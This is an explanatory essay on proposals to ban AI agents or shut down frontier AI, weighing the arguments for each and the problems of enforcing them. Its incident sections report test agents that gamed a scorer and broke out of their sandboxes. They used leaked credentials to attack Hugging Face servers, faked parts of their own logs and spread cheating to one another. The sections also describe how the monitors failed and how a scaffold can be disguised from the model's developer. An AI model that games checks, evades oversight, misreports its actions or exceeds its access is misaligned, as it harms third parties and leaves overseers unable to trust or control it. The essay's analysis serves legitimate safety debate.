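# Banning AI agents and shutting AI down for decades: the arguments for and against

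## What would banning AI agents or shutting AI down for decades mean?

Banning AI agents and shutting AI down for decades are two proposals for reducing the dangers of artificial intelligence. The first would prohibit AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems, whereas chatbots only answer. The second would halt work for decades on frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. People who favour such measures mostly fear that humans will lose control of AI systems, or that someone will misuse them, before researchers have solved alignment, the problem of making a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Two small polls of August 2025, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* on the forum LessWrong and *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed both proposals, as "Ban AI agents"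 and "Shut AI down for decades until something changes radically".

Neither phrase describes a specific policy yet. What each could mean in practice depends on how companies build AI systems, especially the difference between training a model, running it, and letting it act.

### How a model becomes an agent

Developers begin by training a model. In the main stage, pre-training, they feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model whenever it makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then refine the model in post-training,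 for instance by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones.

Running the finished model, called inference, is separate from training. When someone types a question, the model computes an answer using connections that training has already set. A law could therefore stop training but allow inference, so that a company could keep serving its current model but not build a successor. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing time per answer, so a freeze on the largest training runs would not by itself freeze capability.

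The same survey illustrates inference with a person who asks an AI system to plan a trip. The model uses what it has learned about geography, transport and cuisine to write an itinerary, and the traveller then books the trip. A programmer can turn the model into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop. For this trip, the tools might be a web browser, the traveller's calendar and a payment card. The scaffold sends the model the goal (four days in Lisbon in May, under 900 euros) and a list of the tools. The model outputs text requesting a flight search. The scaffold runs the search, appends the results to the text so far, and runs the model again. Later outputs might request a calendar check, a hotel search and eventually a payment. The loop ends when the model outputs that the job is finished or when the scaffold reaches a limit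 the programmer set. The model only produces text throughout, and the scaffold turns that text into purchases, so removing the scaffold leaves a chatbot.

A government could ban agents without shutting AI down, or the reverse, because the two policies restrict different things. An agent ban forbids one way of using models and need not restrict training. Under a shutdown, training better models would be forbidden, but every existing travel-booking agent could keep running.

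Autonomy also comes in degrees. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, sort systems into five levels according to how much of a program's course the model controls. Applied to the trip, the levels run roughly like this:

- The software prints the itinerary and does nothing else with it.
- The model's output selects between two branches that a programmer wrote, say flights or trains.
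- The model picks a tool and fills in the details, such as the dates of a flight search.
- The model also controls what happens next and when to stop, although people still decide which tools exist. This is a multi-step agent, and the Lisbon example belongs here.
- The model writes new code and the system executes it, so that an agent without a suitable tool for some airline's website can make one.

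Mitchell and colleagues call only the last level "fully autonomous", which they define as being able to write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints", and it is the only level they oppose developing. More generally, a fully autonomous agent can choose and carry out actions without a human approving them or being able to limit them. The polls' three-word option doesn't distinguish fully autonomous agents from others, and on its face it covers the travel agent too. Both polls had a separate option, "Ban a certain level of autonomous code writing", which is closer to what these researchers recommend.

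### Calls to stop, 2023 to 2026

The best-known early call for a halt was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols. More than 30,000 people signed, but the laboratories did not pause. Six months later, Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that a "race to the bottom" had kept executives from halting their work.

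Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for some two decades, thought the letter asked for far too little. His article in *Time* magazine that same month, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), called for a moratorium on large training runs that would be "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions for governments or militaries. It also called for a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train a model, which would be lowered as training methods became more efficient. More than 60 years passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, and he argued that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long, or about thirty years. The comparison is loose, since the time it took to build AI has no obvious bearing on the time it will take to make it safe, but it shows why he considered a six-month pause far too short.

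On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay in place until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be developed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. More than 134,000 people have now signed.

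Not all of them agreed on what they had signed. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, presented the statement as a call for a global ban, unlike the 2023 call for a temporary pause. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The text supports both readings, because the prohibition works like a safety licence if you expect scientists to reach that consensus soon and is permanent if you expect they never will.

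By 2026 a milder idea had gained support inside the AI companies. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The petition, as quoted in Fortune (2026), said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, defined the idea more fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Pacing means slowing frontier development without stopping it. Companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators with employee-like access would confirm that they had done so.

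Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about alignment. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he nevertheless describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Even within his company, Anthropic, the terms are not used consistently. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) says that an Anthropic report of June 2026 urged the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause frontier work.

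### Four choices in any prohibition

These proposals are easier to compare once one separates what each forbids, where it applies, how long it lasts and what would end it.

A prohibition can forbid autonomy, capability, training above a certain size, or all development. The agent ban targets autonomy, and the superintelligence statement targets capability. Limiting capability would limit the damage a system can do, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it. The definition of superintelligence can also vary. Hardin describes it as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, a lower bar than essentially all of them. Lawmakers would probably regulate a proxy for capability instead. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) proposed one in response to the objection that "more powerful than GPT-4" has no clear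 meaning. It argued that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. Such a compute threshold is a legal limit on the number of calculations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), used to train a model. Forbidding all frontier development, as a shutdown would, avoids having to specify which capability is dangerous, but it also stops much that is harmless.

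The LessWrong poll listed a pause by one country and a global pause as separate options. The distinction matters because a laboratory abroad can continue after one at home has stopped. How much a national ban on agents would achieve depends on its purpose. A country can keep unreliable products off its own market whatever its neighbours do, but a national ban offers much less protection against agents that attack computers from abroad over the internet.

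A pause is meant to halt frontier development for months or a few years, and a shutdown for decades. Many proposals give no number of years and instead set an exit condition that must be met before the halt is lifted. The superintelligence statement, for example, would turn out to be a pause if scientific consensus and public support arrived in 2030, but a shutdown of that one line of work if they took until 2070. People with very different forecasts can therefore sign it. The polls' shutdown option has both a duration and a condition, and its example of a radical change is "genetic enhancement of intelligence". That example seems to presuppose that people with today's abilities may not be able to solve the alignment problem. It also makes a halt of decades hard to avoid, because any enhanced children would have to grow up first.

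| Proposal | What it forbids | Where | How long | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ban, as in the polls | AI agents of any kind | Not stated | Not stated | None stated |
| Agent ban of Mitchell and colleagues | Fully autonomous agents only | Not stated | Not stated | None stated |
| Pacing, as Amodei defines it | Nothing outright; it limits speed | One company, then democracies, then rivals such as China | Perhaps a year or two of added time | Evaluators confirm that companies have taken adequate care |
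| Short pause of 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All laboratories | At least six months | None; a minimum term only |
| Superintelligence ban of 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Worldwide, by implication | No fixed term | Scientific consensus on safety, and public buy-in |
| Shutdown | All frontier development | Worldwide in the main written versions | Decades | Safe development becomes possible, or a radical change occurs |
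| Permanent ban on human-level AI | Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at almost any task | Not stated | For ever | None |

The Effective Altruism Forum poll ranked its options on a single scale from 1, the most accelerating, to 21, "Never build AGI", with the agent ban at 13 and the shutdown at 20. The scale does not show that these two are different kinds of measure. It also ranks a pause triggered by a major disaster at 14, as stricter than banning agents, although such a pause forbids nothing until the disaster has happened.

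### What a shutdown would leave running

"Shut AI down" could mean two things, which the table does not distinguish. In ordinary English, it means switching AI off, which would end ChatGPT, coding assistants and every other deployed system. It could also mean that companies stop building more capable models while existing ones stay in use. The polls' wording does not make clear which is meant, and respondents may well have interpreted it differently.

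Most written proposals would stop the development of more advanced AI but leave existing systems in use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, would halt work at the frontier for what "could mean decades" while preserving access to current AI applications. The Future of Life Institute made explicit that the pause proposed in 2023 also exempted systems already on the market. Yudkowsky's article is harder to classify because its demands concern training, but it also calls for shutting down all the large clusters of AI chips. Companies run their biggest models for customers on the same kinds of chips, so applying this demand literally would probably take many deployed systems offline as well.

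Both kinds of stop occurred on a small scale in 2026. Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, Fortune reported, so customers lost systems they had been using. OpenAI paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little more than two weeks before releasing it to a limited group, according to The Indian Express. Switching off a model is simple when its developer holds the only copy, but much harder when the model is open-weight, because anyone can download, run and change its trained parameters, and the developer cannot recall them after release.

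A shutdown in the usual sense would leave today's models in service, along with any agents people build on them. Programmers could keep writing better scaffolds for those models unless the rules forbade that too. A shutdown alone would do little for someone mainly worried about the agents already in use, who would also need a ban on agents or some narrower rule about them.

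## Why would anyone ban AI agents?

Bad advice from a chatbot does nothing until someone follows it, whereas an agent can act on a mistake before any person has seen it. People who want to ban agents start from this difference, and their case has roughly four steps:

1. As control over a task passes from a person to an AI system, the risk to people grows.
2. People cannot supervise systems that work much faster than they do and in much larger numbers.
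3. The worst harms that AI could cause require it to act, not only to answer questions.
4. Therefore nobody should build the most autonomous systems.

The argument is incomplete, because many technologies grow riskier as people rely on them more, and governments don't ban them for that reason alone. It also needs the premise that the final step to full autonomy adds too little benefit, beyond what less autonomous or non-agent systems could provide, to justify the added risk. Two papers from 2025 defend versions of the conclusion, and neither would ban ordinary agents like the one that booked the trip to Lisbon.

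### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues support the first premise by examining 14 values that people hope agents will serve or fear they will damage. They gathered these values from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news coverage, and judged how each is affected as a system moves up their five levels of autonomy. They conclude that risk grows with autonomy for nine of the values (accuracy, consistency, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, safety, security, trust and truthfulness). They expect more autonomy to bring benefits as well as risks for the other five (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability).

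Accuracy illustrates their reasoning. Language models sometimes produce false statements that look correct. If a model that only prints an itinerary gets a date wrong, the traveller may notice and correct it. A model that selects tools may start the wrong search because of the same mistake. A multi-step agent carries the error into every later step, buying a flight for the wrong day and then booking a hotel to match. The problem gets worse because people stop checking a system that is usually right.

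Security is their clearest reason for drawing the line at the fifth level. Up to the fourth level, developers control the code an agent can run, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. A fifth-level agent writes and runs new code, so it can create security breaches its developers didn't foresee.

These are judgements. Mitchell and colleagues did not count accidents at each level of autonomy or estimate how much risk each step adds. They also find "no clear benefit" in fully autonomous agents, which seems to conflict with their expectation that benefits rise with autonomy for five of the values. Both could be true if the benefits stop rising at the fourth level, but they don't show that this happens.

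The paper ends with a nuclear false alarm from 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. This is a strong example in favor of human control over irreversible decisions, since those computers could report an attack but not launch one. It is less clear what it implies for an agent that fixes software or books hotels, where most mistakes do little harm.

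Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, but they define full autonomy differently. They distinguish three levels of autonomy: a system at the first achieves objectives that people set, one at the second adapts to changes in its environment, and one at the third develops its own objectives. They call an AI fully autonomous when it is at the third level and lacks responsible human oversight. An agent that writes unrestricted code to achieve its user's goal is therefore fully autonomous for Mitchell and colleagues but not for Adewumi and colleagues. An agent that develops its own goals but uses only a fixed set of tools could meet Adewumi and colleagues' definition without meeting Mitchell and colleagues'.

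Adewumi and colleagues give twelve arguments. The first is that an AI system might replace its assigned goal with one that threatens humanity's existence. Seven more concern bad values or conduct:

- inherited human faults such as deception
- social bias
- evasion of human control
- selfish coordination among agents
- reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded
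- written reasoning that omits what actually drove an answer
- ethical dilemmas that no one knows how to settle

The last four are security holes, job losses, blind trust by users, and the growing number of new AI risks.

The arguments about bias, job losses and blind trust apply to AI in general, since a chatbot can cause all three. The evidence for the twelfth argument isn't specific to agents either. It is a count of AI incidents in the news, kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The count stayed below 100 for about seven years and rose above 600 after February 2023. That rise followed the release of ChatGPT, when few people were using agents, and some of it may reflect greater press attention. The arguments about changed goals, evasion of control and reward hacking bear most directly on autonomy.

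They also answer six objections:

| Objection | Reply of Adewumi and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Taking people out of the loop would speed up progress | It would also leave people redundant and take away their own autonomy |
| Researchers should concentrate on making AI friendly | Developers already try, and their training methods produce problems such as reward hacking |
| Companies and governments already have safety protocols | These are welcome but guarantee nothing |
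| Agents can cooperate with people | An agent that can change its goals can stop cooperating |
| A truly autonomous agent must be ethical | Humans are autonomous and often behave badly |
| AI cannot be fully autonomous, because no rational system would change its final goal | Reconsidering one's goals is a mark of intelligence, and experiments suggest that models can do it |

The fifth objection draws on Kant, for whom acting autonomously means acting on universal moral principles. A Kantian would answer that people who behave badly are not acting autonomously in this sense, so they are not counterexamples. The objection still offers little reassurance, because engineers who build a system that sets its own goals have no guarantee that it will be autonomous in Kant's sense.

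Adewumi and colleagues reject any time limit on their position because some of their arguments would always apply. But they let developers decide the form of human oversight case by case, so in practice they ask more for supervising powerful agents than for abolishing a type of software. Such a rule might not remove many products from the market. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of the criteria that researchers use, most AI agents are not fully autonomous, although where the boundary lies depends on a contested definition.

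### The attack on Hugging Face

Adewumi and colleagues drew some of their evidence from experiments in which researchers strongly pushed models towards a goal and watched whether they disabled oversight. In July 2026, agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, without being told to. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and Mitchell and her co-authors worked there when they wrote their paper.

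OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no open access to the internet. The company left some of its usual safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

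The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. An estimated 30 to 40% of the test's programs could not be exploited in the intended way. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for one another through an internal service meant for installing software. From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports thousands of agents on the message board, more than the investigators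 counted.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data without solving the tasks. But in their written reasoning they assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. Hundreds of them therefore worked on ways to fool the scorer, and some searched Hugging Face for clues about how it operated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) places more emphasis on the search for ready-made solutions. Either way, the effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained the data.

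The agents found login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet and used them together with previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI's technical report says that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion through a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which Hugging Face published on 16 July, describes an attack by an autonomous agent system but does not identify its origin. Hugging Face had no part in the test and did not know who was responsible. OpenAI did not know at first either, and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI's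 network, where agents had gained control of a research cluster. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, and made its role public on 21 July.

The damage was limited. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. The incident therefore only partly supports the third premise. A system that could only answer questions could not have broken into those servers, but it is still an extrapolation to go from stolen credentials to a catastrophe. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one, but that is a forecast about more capable agents.

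### Could people have supervised these agents?

The evidence is better for the second premise, about speed and numbers. Hugging Face had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, and it used AI agents to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. Safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender's questions from an attacker's, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

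Wijk and colleagues had more records to read, including about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They delegated most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 in computing credits, and warn that those agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. The reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of some of the actions taken by the agents under investigation. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning was about fooling the scorer, not people. Still, anyone who supervises agents by reading their logs has to assume the logs are accurate.

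So people clearly cannot keep up unaided, but software can do some of the watching. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved the monitors during its investigation to catch exactly this sort of behaviour. An alert also only helps if people act on it. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity from an earlier run of the same test. Staff traced it to agents that were using the improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.

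### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

The messages on the board affected what other agents did. OpenAI describes a case in which one agent noted in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one continued as though it had authorisation. Others declined to take part, and one called the intrusion "clearly unethical" in its reasoning, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack joined in.

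Redwood Research suspects training is partly to blame. Developers train models to delegate to other agents and cooperate with them, which may make the models generally inclined to do what other agents ask or copy what they do. One agent in the incident reasoned that its task was impossible and its peers were attacking anyway, so it should continue. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that the strength of this influence is unclear. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those on it may have been unusually willing to join.

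Researchers can separate the two explanations experimentally by controlling which agents see a cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments, with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. It could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code that cheated to pass the test.

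In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of what teammates had submitted. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one in the record still cheated. The habit also carried over when agents got a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation. The cheating rate there was 70% among agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had not.

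Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Where honest agents stayed silent, the overall share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds.

These results complicate the first premise. Mitchell and colleagues grade the autonomy of a single system, as do Adewumi and colleagues. But Vaid's agents went from rarely cheating to almost always cheating when the work they could see changed, even though the model and how much freedom it had stayed the same. A regulator who approved agents after testing each one alone could badly underestimate what a thousand of them would do together.

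The same experiments also give opponents of a ban some evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so agents don't inevitably cheat. In the networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% instead of 30%. Some of the cheating came from one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The setting was also narrow, since every task was a programming problem with one broken test, and the network experiments used a single OpenAI model. When Vaid gave the networks a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

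Cheating also spread between agents in a Google DeepMind study, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The agents were proving mathematical theorems, and the platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library. After one agent found a way past the checker, others that browsed the library for good techniques came across fraudulent proofs. The agents never left their test environment, so the study is evidence that cheating can spread between agents, but not that agents can escape.

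### Was it only careless security?

Sceptics have a simpler explanation for the incidents: companies ran dangerous tests carelessly. If so, the companies should contain their tests better, and there is no need to ban agents.

Three incidents at Anthropic fit this explanation well. After reviewing 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic found six in which its Claude models had reached the systems of real organisations. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but Fortune (2026) reported that it did, because an outside partner had misconfigured the test environment. According to Anthropic, Claude mistook the real systems for part of the simulation. In the most serious case, it reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data because the company had the same name as the fictional target. A correct network setting would probably have prevented all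 three incidents.

OpenAI was careless too. Besides the June alert, an internal team had noticed both the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software service. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests two days later, before the people leading the response had understood what the message board was. OpenAI later found that giving its models the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary ChatGPT users get could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold.

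But carelessness doesn't explain everything. OpenAI had removed credentials, blocked known weaknesses and rebuilt the service, and agents still found a new way out within about a day of the restart. They used previously unknown flaws that an ordinary check of the settings would not have revealed. Axios reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough with tens of thousands of agents running. If it had cut the 700 attackers to seven, they could still have done serious damage, because a single agent found the working credentials and shared them with the rest.

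The larger problem for the negligence reading is what the agents did once they were out. Claude's instructions misinformed it about where it was, but OpenAI's agents were told to use only the intended weakness. Most of them carried on with the attack even though their reasoning repeatedly described it as outside the task. Weak security explains how they reached Hugging Face but not why they attacked it. OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to training, during which complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common and some of the cheating was rewarded. One could call that negligence too, but then the remedy has to include training better-behaved models, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

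OpenAI's response addresses both explanations. It is strengthening its sandboxes and monitoring, and training models to stop when a task is impossible. It also says it will slow the growth of capabilities when safeguards fall behind, which is closer to the pacing Amodei proposes than to a ban.

A ban would not necessarily have stopped the attack either. A ban on selling agents would not have covered OpenAI's research model, which was never for sale. Mitchell and colleagues oppose developing fully autonomous agents at all, so their rule would also apply to unreleased models. But OpenAI meant its agents to run code only within a sandbox, and could have argued in good faith that they were not fully autonomous, since they exceeded their constraints only by breaking out. To prevent that, a rule would have to cover any agent capable of escaping, whatever limits its developer intends. Developers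 find out which agents can escape largely by running tests like the one that went wrong.

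## Could a ban on AI agents be defined and enforced?

A law against agents would first require identifying them, which is difficult because the same model can be a chatbot or an agent depending on its scaffold, the software around it. A basic scaffold takes only a few dozen lines of code, which a competent programmer can write in an afternoon and a chatbot can write for anyone else.

A ban on AI agents would regulate a use of models rather than a separate object. Police can seize an illegal machine gun wherever they find it, but a ban on agents would be more like the rule against holding a phone while driving. The phone is legal and nearly everyone owns one, so an officer has to catch the driver using it.

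### Four definitions and six systems

Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, quotes a common definition, under which agentic systems "perceive context, set and update goals, plan, and take action through tools or environments". That is good enough for a discussion, but people need to know exactly what a prohibition covers before they can obey it. Lawmakers could try something simpler, and define an agent as a system that does one of the following:

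- acts without a person approving each step
- changes things outside the conversation
- runs beyond a set limit, say 30 minutes or 50 steps
- sets its own subgoals

The table applies each definition to typical versions of six systems. The trading algorithm follows rules that its programmers wrote. The home-made loop is a scaffold a hobbyist built around an open-weight model, with a web browser and an email account as tools.

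| System | Acts without approval of each step | Changes things outside the conversation | Runs past 30 minutes or 50 steps | Sets its own subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with web search | Yes | No | No | Yes, in a small way |
| Coding assistant | Depends on the user's settings | Yes | On long jobs | Yes |
| Trading algorithm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spam filter | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
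| Shopping agent | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Home-made loop | Yes | Yes | If its owner lets it | Yes |

A rule requiring a person to approve each step would outlaw spam filters, because nobody approves each message they move to the junk folder. It would also outlaw chatbots that look something up without asking. But it would allow a coding assistant whose user approves every step without reading any of them.

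A definition based on whether a system changes anything outside itself would exempt chatbots but still cover spam filters and trading algorithms. It would miss an agent that searches the web for leaked passwords and reports them to its user, even though OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face partly by using exposed passwords. Reading also can't always be separated from changing, because a request for a web page can carry information. An agent with only a search tool could therefore send a stolen file to someone else's server.

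The time limit works worst. It covers the spam filter, which runs for years, but not a shopping agent that spends 900 euros in four minutes. It's also easy to evade. The hobbyist's loop can save its notes at step 49 and start a new run that reads them, and a single step can launch a program that takes thousands of actions.

Defining an agent as a system that sets its own subgoals comes closest to what people usually mean by the word. This definition excludes the spam filter and the trading algorithm, which have no subgoals. It covers the chatbot, which sets a subgoal when it looks up hotel prices to answer whether Lisbon or Porto is cheaper in May. It does not cover a hacking tool that uses a model only to carry out an attack whose every stage was written in advance by the tool's author. An inspector would also have trouble identifying a subgoal without reading the model's written reasoning,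 which may omit what drove its output.

Combining two of the definitions works much better. If an agent is a system that both sets its own subgoals and changes things outside the conversation, then the coding assistant, the shopping agent and the home-made loop are agents and the other three systems are not. That matches ordinary usage, and the definition Goodman quotes also has both elements. A ban based on this definition still wouldn't cover the password searcher or the scripted hacking tool, but many workable laws have gaps of that size.

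The draft AI AGENT Act, a proposed American law that would register shopping agents and similar agents, avoids the technical question by covering any "software-based agent" that a user has authorised to deal with a large online platform. That may be enough for a register, because companies that want access will come forward. But the targets of a ban would have reason to hide, so enforcing it would require finding them.

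### Model developers and cloud hosts

The company that runs a model is in the best position to find agents. When a developer serves a model from its own computers, it receives every request, and an agent's requests tend to list tools and to arrive every few seconds, each repeating the earlier text with a new result added at the end. A regulator could order developers to refuse such requests and could inspect their records to check that they comply.

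Developers already treat some outside scaffolds differently. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine* reports that Anthropic announced that subscribers to Claude Code, its coding agent, would pay extra to connect it to OpenClaw, a popular free agent program. Anthropic cited engineering constraints. Users who paid could still connect OpenClaw, so this was not a ban, but it suggests that developers can single out at least the well-known scaffolds.

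A programmer who wanted to hide an agent could leave out the list of tools and ask the model, in ordinary prose, to write "SEARCH" and a query whenever it needs information. To the developer, this would look like a customer having a long conversation. Training models to refuse such requests would also make the chatbot less useful, because users often want a search query or a line of code as the answer.

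None of this works for open-weight models. Once someone has downloaded the model, its developer doesn't see their requests, and the user can retrain it to use tools even if it was trained not to. Both hobbyists and businesses use these models. Fortune (2026) reports that Airbnb's customer service agent uses Qwen, a model that Alibaba gives away. A government could forbid companies to publish new open-weight models that are good at using tools, but copies of the old ones would stay in circulation.

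The largest open-weight models need more computing power than most people own, so many users rent it from cloud hosts. A host knows who its customers are and how much computing they use, but it can't easily tell which of them run agents, because chatbots and agents use the same chips for the same kind of calculation. To find out, it would have to read its customers' data. Even then, it might see only the text going into and out of the model, because the scaffold that acts on that text can run on a laptop elsewhere. The chip monitoring that a worldwide shutdown would need is little help for finding agents, because a single agent uses far fewer chips than a large training run.

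Hosts would find it easier to spot a commercial product that runs the whole agent in the cloud, as Meta's Muse, which shops on a user's behalf, does. According to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026), each user gets a virtual machine (a simulated computer on remote hardware), and the agent browses from there.

### Websites and payment firms

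Website operators can observe what a visitor does, whichever model is behind it, so they can in principle block an agent built on an open-weight model as well as any other. Amazon has tried to block agents both in court and on its own website.

The court case concerned Comet, a web browser that the AI company Perplexity released in 2025 with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon had already told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store. Browsers normally send each website a label, called a user-agent string, that identifies the software. A label showing that an agent was active would have let Amazon block it, and Perplexity chose not to send one. Amazon sued in November 2025, mostly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction, which the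 federal appeals court for the western states suspended while Perplexity appealed.

On 4 August the appeals court threw out the injunction. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) based the decision on how Comet works. Its assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The Act punishes "whoever" enters a computer without authorisation, which means a person, and Smith held that the assistant is a tool. On these facts, it was therefore the shopper who entered Amazon's computers.

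Smith was also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping the agent gain access. A ban on using agents would expose them to it deliberately. If an agent is its user's tool, the user is the natural defendant, and a government would have to decide whether it wants to prosecute people for using an agent to make routine purchases.

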